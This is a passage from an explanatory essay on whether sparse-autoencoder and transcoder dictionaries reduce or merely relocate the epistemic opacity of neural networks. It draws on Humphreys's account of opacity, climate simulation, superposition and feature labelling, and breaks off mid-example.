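# Does decomposing a neural network's activations into features reduce its epistemic opacity or relocate it?

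## What does it mean to say that a computation is epistemically opaque?

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to people when they do not know all the parts of it that matter for their knowledge of its result. Philosophers developed the idea for computer simulations, such as climate simulations, which trace how a system changes over time by approximating solutions to a model's equations. They have since extended it to neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. Researchers have built tools that redescribe the numbers inside a neural network in words, but it is still unclear whether those tools reduce opacity or move it elsewhere.

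The German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology lead the development of ICON, a program that simulates weather and climate. ICON divides the atmosphere and the ocean into cells and stores numbers for each cell, such as wind, temperature and humidity. It then advances time by a small step and computes the new numbers from the old ones. The equations it uses are known. The part of the program that computes how the air moves solves the Euler equation, a simplified form of the standard equations of fluid motion.

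Nobody can follow a run of the climate model. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with some 5 × 10^10 cells, each about 1.25 kilometres across, which together hold about 10^12 numbers at any moment. *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* (Hoefler, Calotoiu and colleagues, 2024) considers a simpler set-up at nearly the same resolution, with more than 630,000 lines of code and a main time step of ten seconds. It estimates that simulating thirty years takes about 11 × 10^21 arithmetic operations. If eight billion people each checked one operation a second, they would need more than forty thousand years. A child with a calculator could check any single operation, so the only obstacle is how many there are.

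### Humphreys's two definitions

The usual definitions come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In a 2004 book, he called simulations opaque because most of their steps cannot be inspected directly. He defined the idea precisely in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is at least one "epistemically relevant element" of the process that X does not know at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

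A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent doesn't know every epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. It is essentially opaque if the agent, given its nature, could never know all those elements at once. One unknown element is enough for opacity, so under this definition a program is opaque both to an engineer who knows nearly everything about it and to a passer-by who knows nothing. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that it is more useful to let opacity come in degrees, and Humphreys left room for this by remarking that readers could define partial and full opacity for themselves. We need some such notion of degree to ask whether a method *reduces* opacity.

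An epistemically relevant element is, roughly, a part of the process that someone must know to justify or explain the result for a given purpose. Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant will depend on the kind of process. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to keep. Likewise, a programmer checking that ICON's code solves its equations correctly needs to know about rounding errors, while a meteorologist asking why a simulated storm turned north mostly does not. Critics have found the notion too vague and offered rival definitions of opacity.

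Both definitions are relative to an agent. The workings of a climate model may be opaque to the minister who reads its forecasts and much less so to the people who wrote it. The plain definition is also relative to a time. San Pedro points out that a process can be opaque to someone today and transparent to the same person next year. Essential opacity doesn't change as the agent learns, because it depends on what the agent is able to know. Beisbart suggests in *Opacity thought through* (2021) that when philosophers call simulations opaque without saying to whom, they mean opaque to a human being or a scientist of average abilities.

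The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) treats essential opacity as a different kind of opacity, not just a stronger one, while San Pedro treats it as a special case of the ordinary kind. San Pedro seems to be right logically, since an agent who can never know something does not know it now. But the encyclopedia's distinction is useful for thinking about remedies, because training may cure someone's ignorance of a program but will not enable a human to read 10^21 operations.

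### The anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys thought opacity was a symptom of computational science pushing humans away from the centre of knowledge. Theories of knowledge from Locke and Kant onwards had nearly always been about what humans can know and how, but he argued that for a growing number of questions the best available authority is a machine. He called the resulting problem the anthropocentric predicament: how can we, as humans, understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond our own abilities? It arises in what he named the hybrid scenario, where machines do part of the science and people still have to use it. In a fully automated science, nobody would need to put the results into human terms. Science today is still hybrid, so its results have to suit both the computers that produce them and the people who read them.

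Science has long divided its labour among people none of whom knows the whole. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser recalls the mathematical tables that France commissioned during the Revolution for its new decimal system. Human computers did the sums, each knowing only a small part of the work, but a master mathematician could in principle check every step. The project was surveyable, meaning that people could check it from start to finish. Charles Babbage took it as a model for his calculating engine. ICON poses a different problem, because no one can check all its steps, and hiring more assistants would not change that.

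Humphreys was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. In his reply, he called it a fantasy to say, as the philosopher Stöckler had, that everything in a simulation could in principle be worked out without computers. A weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for prediction, even if its mathematics is sound, and a proof that some idealised being could follow a computation does not help the people who must decide whether to trust it. Humphreys accepted that arguments about what is possible in principle can be useful, for instance to show that some knowledge is out of reach for everyone. But he held that the question for science as people do it is what they can do in practice.

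### Essential and practical opacity

Many writers now contrast essential opacity with *practical* opacity, which more time, money, skill or better tools could remove. Later writers added the second term to Humphreys's account, which has a weaker notion that covers ignorance from any cause and a stronger one for ignorance that comes from the agent's nature. Schliesser, for example, paraphrases the distinction in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* by saying that the inability to follow a computation "can be practical or in principle".

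Practical opacity has many causes. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, notes that the literature attributes it to lack of technical skill and poor working standards as well as to the nature of the agent. Secrecy can also cause it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its owner keeps the program private, but its documentation indicates that it is not especially complicated, so publishing it would remove most of the opacity.

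ICON is harder to classify. Humphreys counted simulations as essentially opaque, but Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes "impossible" in Humphreys's stronger definition to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On this reading, there is no fixed limit on what humans can know, and a technique that makes better use of those resources lets them know more. The reading has some support, since Humphreys writes that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations. It fits less well with the phrase about the agent's nature, because more computing power speeds up the simulation without making the human reader any faster.

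People can handle the equations of a simple pendulum on paper, but they need a computer for a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. Frigg and Reiss imagined that mathematicians might one day invent new functions that solve such intractable equations directly. Humphreys replied that the opacity would then disappear. People's abilities and lifespans would be the same, but they would have a shorter route to the result. So even the opacity that he calls essential belongs to a particular process. People can deal with it by getting to know the process, which may be hopeless, or by finding a different, shorter account that does the same job. The second way is the one that matters for neural networks, and it raises the question of when a shorter account does the same job.

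### The mountain of tape

Even someone who could read every step might not understand the computation. Humphreys quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines knowing everything about water molecules and having a computer good enough to follow each one in a glass of water. "All you would have would be a mountain of computer tape," Weinberg wrote. The tape would give the position of every molecule at every moment, but a reader wouldn't find turbulence, entropy or temperature anywhere on it.

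Temperature depends on the average energy of the molecules' random motion, so anyone who knows what to compute can get it from the tape. But the tape doesn't include that knowledge. Physicists had thermometers and a theory of heat long before they could say what molecules were doing, so they already had a word for temperature, a way to measure it, and an independent check on any attempt to derive it from the molecules' motion. Humphreys observes that many higher-level concepts come ready-made from other theories in this way. But when a simulation follows many individual agents, each with its own simple rules, a pattern may appear in the whole for which nobody yet has a description, and researchers have to make one up.

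The tape therefore presents a different difficulty from the 10^21 operations, which people understand individually but cannot get through. People could read the whole tape and still not learn what they wanted, because it is written in the wrong terms. In both cases, an account in better terms would be useful, provided that it accurately describes the underlying process.

### Numbers without names

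A neural network presents both difficulties. It is a program that passes numbers through a series of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by factors called *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is an *activation*. If the incoming list is (2, 3) and the weights for one unit of the next layer are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, which the function turns into 0. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the result would be 4. In general, a layer computes f(Wa + b), where a is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a list of added constants and f is the nonlinear function. Large language models, which produce text, also use other operations, but those too are plain arithmetic.

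The weights stay fixed while people use the network, but the activations change with every input. Developers usually start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure the error in its output, and have a program adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this a very large number of times. As Zednik explains, developers choose the architecture, the learning procedure and the training data, but not the final values of the weights. They can look up those values at any time.

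Every number in a language model can be read, but none comes with a meaning, because no engineer reserved a place for sarcasm or for the capital of France. The comparison with ICON shows that size is only part of the problem. Klocke and colleagues point out that storing the state of their simulated Earth takes more memory than the largest trillion-parameter AI models announced at the time. Yet each of the 10^12 numbers in that state has a known meaning, because programmers reserved a place for each quantity, such as the humidity of a given cell, before the simulation ran.

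Humphreys later took up this difference himself. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes how he came to speak of the "representational opacity" of neural networks, whose internal representations are "constructed by the computer, not by humans". These representations are also distributed, meaning that many units help represent one thing and each unit helps represent many. Reading the units one at a time therefore helps about as little as reading Weinberg's tape one molecule at a time. Humphreys and Alvarado also wondered whether some of these representations match no human concept and might always be unknowable.

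*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues, about the learning process as a whole, that researchers can have full access to the learning mechanism and still not understand the learning. Some writers conclude that the opacity is one of principle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes the sheer number of weights and connections as a source of opacity in practice, and says that there will often be opacity in principle too, because the systems form their own models of the data. That inference seems too quick. If nobody chose what a number in the network means, nobody can look its meaning up, but researchers may still be able to discover it.

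The contrast with simulations is also less sharp than ICON's labels suggest. Climate models use simplified formulas to represent processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, has argued that the people who build and use climate models do not always understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures. We can know what a variable stands for without understanding how it contributes to the result. The same might be true of the numbers in a neural network, even if someone could name them.

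Dictionary methods try to supply such names. They rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a list that may contain millions, and most features get a short label in words. If features describe a network as temperature describes a glass of water, they provide a vocabulary that the raw numbers lack, and people who rely on the network know more about it than before. But the best-known of these methods finds its features with a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a trained neural network, and another AI model usually writes the labels, so anyone who trusts the labelled list relies on both. If the autoencoder and the labelling model are as hard to know as the original network, and matter as much for the purpose at hand, the opacity has been relocated rather than reduced.

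## How do dictionary methods turn activations into labelled features?

The simplest way to label the numbers inside a network is to find out what each of its units, or *neurons*, responds to. This works for some neurons, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons corresponding to a recognisable property of the input seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. A neuron in an image-recognition network responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and seeing one respond tells an observer little about the input.

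### Superposition

The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions. In a layer with two neurons, each activation is a point in a plane, and a direction is an arrow from the origin. Suppose such a layer records three properties of a text, each with an arrow of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two:

- d1 = (1, 0) for "mentions a dog"
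- d2 = (−1/2, √3/2) for "is in French"
- d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2) for "asks a question"

An English statement about a dog then produces the activation (1, 0), and a French statement about something else produces roughly (−0.5, 0.87). The first neuron's value depends on all three properties and the second neuron's on two of them, so neither neuron has a single meaning, though each arrow does. We can test an activation for a property by multiplying it by the property's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the products. For (1, 0), this gives 1 for the dog and −1/2 for each of the other two properties. Replacing negative results with zero leaves only the dog.

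The scheme makes mistakes when properties coincide. A French statement about a dog produces d1 + d2 = (1/2, √3/2), and the test gives 1/2 for the dog and 1/2 for French, which are the right properties at half their strength. A French question about a dog produces (0, 0), the same as a text with none of the properties, because the three arrows cancel. But if each property independently occurs in one text in a hundred, two or more coincide in only about three texts in ten thousand, so the layer gains a third property and rarely makes mistakes. If the properties were common, the mistakes would outweigh the gain, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested the idea by training small networks to store five made-up features in two dimensions while varying how often the features occurred. It found that networks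 store extra features this way when the features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for nearly perpendicular arrows. The overlap of two arrows of length 1 is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, which is 0 for perpendicular arrows and 1 for identical ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematician Welch's result that the largest overlap among n arrows in m dimensions, ignoring signs, is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For three arrows in a plane, this bound is 1/2, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For 81,920 arrows in 5,120 dimensions, it is only about 0.014.

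Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two properties stored along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both properties, although the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause of polysemanticity, using the example of one neuron, either on or off, that helps predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If the neuron turns on for only one word, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it turns on for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two words. If rotated directions were the only cause of polysemanticity, a dictionary would need no more features than the layer has neurons.

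Researchers can read the arrows directly from a toy model but have to estimate them in a large language model, so superposition remains a hypothesis there. Tom Henighan, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), compares the hypothesis to the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. That theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to derive results about steam engines that still hold. Henighan thinks the superposition hypothesis may well be false too, but could still be correct enough to be useful.

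### What a sparse autoencoder computes

We chose the arrows in the example, but nobody knows which arrows a trained network has, or how many. Dictionary methods try to work them out from the activations alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* identifies this as sparse dictionary learning, a problem Olshausen and Field studied in the 1990s. The task is to take many lists of numbers and find a set of directions such that each list is a combination of only a few of them.

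Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and save the activation at one layer for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the saved activations. Its *encoder* takes an activation a and computes one number per feature:

s = max(0, Ea + e)

This is an ordinary network layer, with weights E and constants e. The resulting list s is the *code*, and each entry is the strength of one feature on that token. In a dictionary of a million features the code has a million entries, nearly all of them zero. The *decoder* then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant b, to rebuild the activation:

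â = b + s1·d1 + s2·d2 + … + sn·dn

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to lower the *loss*, averaged over the saved activations:

loss = |a − â|² + λ(s1 + s2 + … + sn)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is a penalty on the strengths that pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose the number λ, which sets how much error they will accept in exchange for fewer nonzero strengths. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, allow other lengths, so they multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

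The penalty also trains the autoencoder to underestimate the strengths of features. Suppose an activation lies along one feature's direction, with a true strength of 1. If the autoencoder assigns it strength s, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is smallest at a strength of 0.9 rather than the true 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this underestimate by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. Researchers can then choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. Other designs give each feature its own learned threshold and set any strength below it to zero.

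The encoder is deliberately simple. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the sparsest code exactly, and Bricken and colleagues tried several classic approximations before settling on the autoencoder, partly because it copes with very large amounts of data. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. The encoder's single step of multiplying, adding and setting negative values to zero is about what one of the network's own layers can do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated this argument in 2024 but, as Shi and colleagues point out, did not test it.

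### Two codes for one activation

The three arrows show how much depends on the preference for sparsity. Take the activation (1, 0). The code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds it, since 1·d1 = (1, 0). But so does the code (2, 1, 1):

2·d1 + d2 + d3 = (2 − 1/2 − 1/2, √3/2 − √3/2) = (1, 0)

Because the arrows add up to zero, we can raise all three strengths by the same amount t without changing the total. Every code of the form (1 + t, t, t) therefore rebuilds the activation perfectly, and only the penalty differs between them. The penalty is λ(1 + 3t), which is λ for (1, 0, 0) and 4λ for (2, 1, 1), so the loss is lowest at t = 0. An encoder that keeps only one active feature also produces (1, 0, 0), because it can't produce the other codes.

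The code (1, 0, 0) describes a text that mentions a dog, and (2, 1, 1) describes a French question that has a lot to do with dogs. The activation alone doesn't determine which text produced it. The later layers receive only the activation, so they cannot distinguish the two texts, and the choice of code doesn't affect predictions of what those layers do next. But the choice matters to someone who wants to know what the activation represents about the text. The shorter description is likely to be correct only if the three properties seldom occur together. So when researchers chose the loss, they built an assumption about how properties are distributed into the decomposition.

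Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that working out thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers looks impossible, and that only the requirement that the code be sparse makes it possible. The sparsity assumption can be partly tested by looking at many activations together. If texts rarely had more than one of our three properties, the activations would lie along three rays from the origin, visible on a plot. If the properties mixed freely, the points would spread over the plane without forming rays. But training produces a dictionary in either case, and a second training run may produce a somewhat different one.

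A dictionary of this kind also assumes that each feature is a single straight direction. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle. Altering the activations within the plane of the circle changed the model's answers to two kinds of calendar question, which suggests that the model uses the circle. An autoencoder has to cover a circle with several separate directions, which would hide that the days form a cycle. The interpretation is still disputed, because ordinary features that tend to occur together can also produce a circle when a network compresses them into one layer.

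### Scoring a dictionary

Researchers usually report two scores for a dictionary. The first, L0, is the average number of features active on each token. The second is the share of variance explained. To compute it, they divide the mean squared reconstruction error by the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. The score is 100% for perfect reconstruction and 0% if the dictionary does no better than guessing the average.

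The two scores pull against each other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* lists results for dictionaries of 131,072 features, trained on a small four-layer language model at three settings of λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Average active features | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

Describing each token with nine features leaves out about two and a half times as much as describing it with eighty. No fact about the language model makes either setting correct. Anthropic's team chose the value that gave them the most useful features for later analysis.

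Good scores don't guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active feature, because it would have a direction for every possibility. In our plane, 360 features, one for each degree of the compass, are enough to come close. Every activation is within half a degree of some feature, so one active feature rebuilds it with a squared error of less than 0.01% of its squared length. This dictionary scores very well on both reconstruction and sparsity, but we learn nothing from it about dogs or French.

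Activations can also vary greatly along a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary autoencoder had 593 features near one high-variance direction. When the experimenters scrambled the activations along that direction for tokens after the first, the model's output hardly changed. They also trained an autoencoder to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers, and that autoencoder had two features near the same direction.

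This is why researchers also put the rebuilt activation back into the language model and measure how well the model still predicts text. The result still depends on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 this way, their largest dictionary preserved 98.2% of the performance compared with setting the activation to zero, which ruins the model. But GPT-4 running on the rebuilt activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. They prefer the second comparison because even a bad dictionary does much better than setting the activation to zero.

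### From features to labels

After training, a feature has a direction and an index number but no label, because neither the loss nor the encoder uses descriptions in words. To label it, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and the autoencoder and find the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. For feature 31,164,353 of their largest dictionary, the passages shown all mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

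No one can read passages for millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model do it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes giving the passages to a stronger language model and asking for a short description of what they have in common. A language model can also check a label. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, rate how well about a thousand passages per feature fitted a proposed description. Nearly every passage that activated the Golden Gate feature strongly was about the bridge, but those that activated it weakly also included passages about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so the label fits strong activations better than weak ones. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton's team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

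Researchers can also start with a property and look for features that correspond to it. They collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then find the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups. *Qwen-Scope* recommends both approaches for finding features to use in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. The comparison needs no labelling model, but it can only find properties that researchers thought to look for.

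Either way, the label describes the inputs on which a feature is active. Bricken and colleagues also want to be able to interpret how changing the feature's strength affects later layers, and they want that interpretation to agree with the label. The usual training loss does not use these effects, so they can count as independent evidence for or against a label. This makes them the nearest equivalent here to the thermometer reading that the physicists of the previous section could compare with a temperature computed from molecules.

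### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder redescribes the state of a network at one point, but not how the network gets from one state to the next. Language models alternate between *attention* layers, which carry information from one token to another, and *MLP* layers, which do the multiplying, adding and cutting off described earlier. Even with one dictionary for the activations before an MLP layer and another for those after it, we would still have to trace how features in the first lead to features in the second through all the polysemantic neurons in between.

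A *transcoder* replaces the MLP layer's computation. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it to produce the layer's output from the layer's input, again with only a few active features. Its features therefore stand for steps in a computation, such as "when the input looks like this, add that to the output".

This makes some connections easy to calculate. Between layers, a language model keeps a running total to which every layer adds its output. Suppose feature i belongs to the transcoder for an early layer and feature j to the transcoder for a later one. If feature j is active, the direct contribution of i to j is

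s_i × (d_i · u_j)

where s_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is the direction it adds to the running total, u_j is the row of encoder weights that feature j uses to read the total, and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding. Only s_i changes with the input. The other factor comes from the transcoders' weights, so researchers can compute it once and for all. With ordinary autoencoders both factors change with every input.

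The formula describes the transcoders, though, and Shi and colleagues stress that it holds for the language model only as far as the transcoders imitate its layers well. It also treats where attention sends information as given. Published tests give conflicting results on how well transcoders imitate the layers. Dunefsky and colleagues, who introduced the method for language models in 2024, found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on three small models. The first Gemma Scope project at Google DeepMind found transcoders worse than autoencoders at all six layers it compared in a model with two billion weights. Each group may have tuned its preferred method more carefully.

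It is also unclear how much transcoders' features differ from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle. If so, either those neurons are better units than people usually assume, or the transcoder features have the same faults as neurons.

A later variant, the *cross-layer transcoder*, reads the running total at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, so a feature that persists through the network needs only one entry. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show which features influenced the output on a particular prompt.

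### How large dictionaries have become

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on eight billion activations from a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. They didn't know whether the method would work on a model that people used.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. Each dictionary used fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were *dead*, meaning that they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of the features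 in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working features. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of working features per dimension.

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They set each feature's initial encoder weights equal to its direction, and trained dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the features were dead at the end of training. The remaining 15 million or so outnumbered the live features in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice as large. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

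Since then, published work has mostly spread to more layers and more models. In their September 2026 survey of the field, Shi and colleagues still cited the 2024 dictionaries of 16 and 34 million features as examples of the largest scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion weights. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests some of these dictionaries, in sizes of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. *Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, covers every layer of seven Qwen models with dictionaries of about 33,000 to 131,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. The models under study have also grown. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* presents two autoencoders for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights.

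The dictionary for a single layer is now smaller than in 2024, but the set for a whole model is still large. The widest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have 131,072 features for each of 48 layers, or about 6.3 million in all. Researchers chose these sizes for training, and nobody has counted the features in a language model. The first Gemma Scope release, with more than 400 autoencoders, included a warning that many of its features probably overlap, so 30 million entries would not mean that a model has 30 million features.

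The dictionaries can also be larger than the networks they describe. For a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, *Qwen-Scope* has 81,920 features per layer, each with a direction of 5,120 numbers and another 5,120 encoder weights. That makes about 840 million weights per layer and 54 billion over the model's 64 layers, twice as many as the model has. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights. People who use these dictionaries read the descriptions of the active features rather than the weights, which are as unlabelled as those of the original network.

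## What would have to be known for the opacity to be gone?

Suppose researchers had a perfect dictionary of features for every layer of a language model. The dictionaries would reconstruct every activation without error and label every feature correctly, and a log would record how strongly each feature was active on each token. Nobody has all this for any language model. If a model would still be opaque to people who had it, then better dictionaries alone cannot remove the opacity.

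Suppose a company uses a language model to sort its customers' emails and forward some of them to a human. For one forwarded email, the log lists two active features that look important, "asks for a refund" and "sounds angry", each with a strength of 1. Philosophers who have tried to improve on Humphreys's definition would disagree about whether the company now knows why the model forwarded the email, because they disagree about what the company would have to know. They also use the word "opacity" differently. Beisbart (2026) points out that in machine learning it can be an umbrella term for many difficulties, or the name of one specific problem that explains why people have them.

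### How finely to divide the process

Humphreys called a process opaque to anyone who does not know all its epistemically relevant elements. Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never settled what the elements are, and that every way of dividing up a simulation seems to cause trouble. We can describe a climate simulation as one long calculation, a series of atmospheric states, a series of function calls, or an enormous number of additions and multiplications. If the elements are whole states, they are plausibly relevant, but there are few enough of them for scientists to examine in the output, so the simulation would not be opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. If they don't all matter, someone can miss many of them without the simulation being opaque to that person.

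Humphreys made it harder to insist that removing opacity requires knowing the small elements. He accepted that leaving out details can improve understanding, and he compared simulations to scientific instruments. Beisbart notes that if scientists can use an instrument without knowing much about how it works, many details of a simulation may be irrelevant too.

Features describe a network's computation in more detail than whole states do, but in less detail than single arithmetic operations. If 100 features are active in each of 64 layers, a dictionary of the kind published for Qwen models describes one token with 6,400 labels, while the largest of those models performs tens of billions of multiplications to process it. Unlike a single multiplication, a label also names something a person might give as a reason.

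So features may well escape the dilemma, but that doesn't help the company. The dilemma was an objection to Humphreys's claim that simulations are opaque. His definition applies if the process can be divided into elements that matter but are too numerous to know. To shorten the list, the company would have to leave out the features that have no effect on forwarding. For example, "is in French" may be active throughout an email without affecting where the email goes. But a label describes what a feature responds to, so the company can't tell from the labels alone which features it can ignore.

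Beisbart also asks what it means to *know* an element. Someone might know that it exists, what function it has, what its inputs and outputs are, or that its result is correct. The perfect list shows that a feature exists and how strong it is, and describes the inputs that activate it, but it does not show the feature's function in the rest of the computation.

Humphreys might reply that all this depends on the person and their project. Beisbart rejects that answer because it would make a process transparent to anyone who didn't care about its elements. This objection is much weaker if we specify the purpose first. If the company wants to find out whether polite customers get worse service, what the model does with "sounds angry" matters whether or not the manager is interested.

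### Checking every step

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, replace Humphreys's elements with the steps of a justification. They treat the computation as an argument from premises to a conclusion. They define a process as opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then have access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification. An agent may lack access because the computer discards its intermediate results too quickly. An agent with access to every step may still not have time to check them all. The idea of surveying comes from the philosophy of mathematics, where philosophers argued over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. Beisbart thinks this definition avoids his dilemma, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand however we divide it.

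The definition allows people to treat a group of steps they already understand as one step. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. It has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check that it gives 0 for 0 + 0, 1 for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, and 10 (binary for two) for 1 + 1. After that, they can take its results as justified. A programmer who knows the hardware this well could write a machine-code program that prints "hello world" and justify every step of its execution.

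The company would like to treat "sounds angry" as a single step in the same way. But the programmer can skip the inside of the half-adder because they know how it works. In the largest Qwen model, each feature's strength is computed from 5,120 numbers, and nobody can list all the possible inputs as we did for the half-adder's four. An employee who takes the label on trust can name the step's result but can't justify the label, even if it is correct.

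Beisbart also points out that the argument justifies only a conditional conclusion. It shows that the outcome follows from the model's equations and initial conditions, but leaves open whether the equations describe the world. For a climate simulation, it is worth establishing that the outcome follows, because the program might solve its equations badly. Scientists call this *verification*, and since they can't do it by hand, they test the program on problems with known solutions. Beisbart therefore complains that the definition only renames a familiar difficulty.

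It fits neural networks even less well. Unless the code or hardware is faulty, a network's output follows from its weights and its input, and the company has no reason to doubt the multiplications. The company wants to know on what grounds the model forwarded the email and whether those grounds were good. Checking the arithmetic would answer neither question, and labels do not help with that check. Durán and Formanek accept that most simulations are opaque. They argue for computational reliabilism, which bases trust on evidence that the computation is reliable, rather than for more checking.

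How quickly people can do the checking also matters. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as the inability to follow the steps from input to output in time for the person responsible for the decision. Humphreys had also written of computations too fast for humans to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Schliesser and Creel both seem right, because he is concerned with how long the explanation takes and she with how long the computation takes. It doesn't matter that the model sorts an email in a second, but if people need a week to explain one decision and the model makes a thousand a day, most explanations will come too late.

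### States and the rules that connect them

Alvarado and Humphreys proposed another criterion in 2017, which Beisbart quotes. To avoid being opaque, a representation must present the system's states in a way that is "open to explicit scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans", and it must present the transitions between those states by rules that are open in the same way.

The perfect list meets the condition on states, but it includes no rules. Let r be the strength of "asks for a refund" and a the strength of "sounds angry", and suppose that the model follows one of these rules:

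- Rule A: forward the email if 2r + 3a is greater than 4.
- Rule B: forward the email if 5r is greater than 4.

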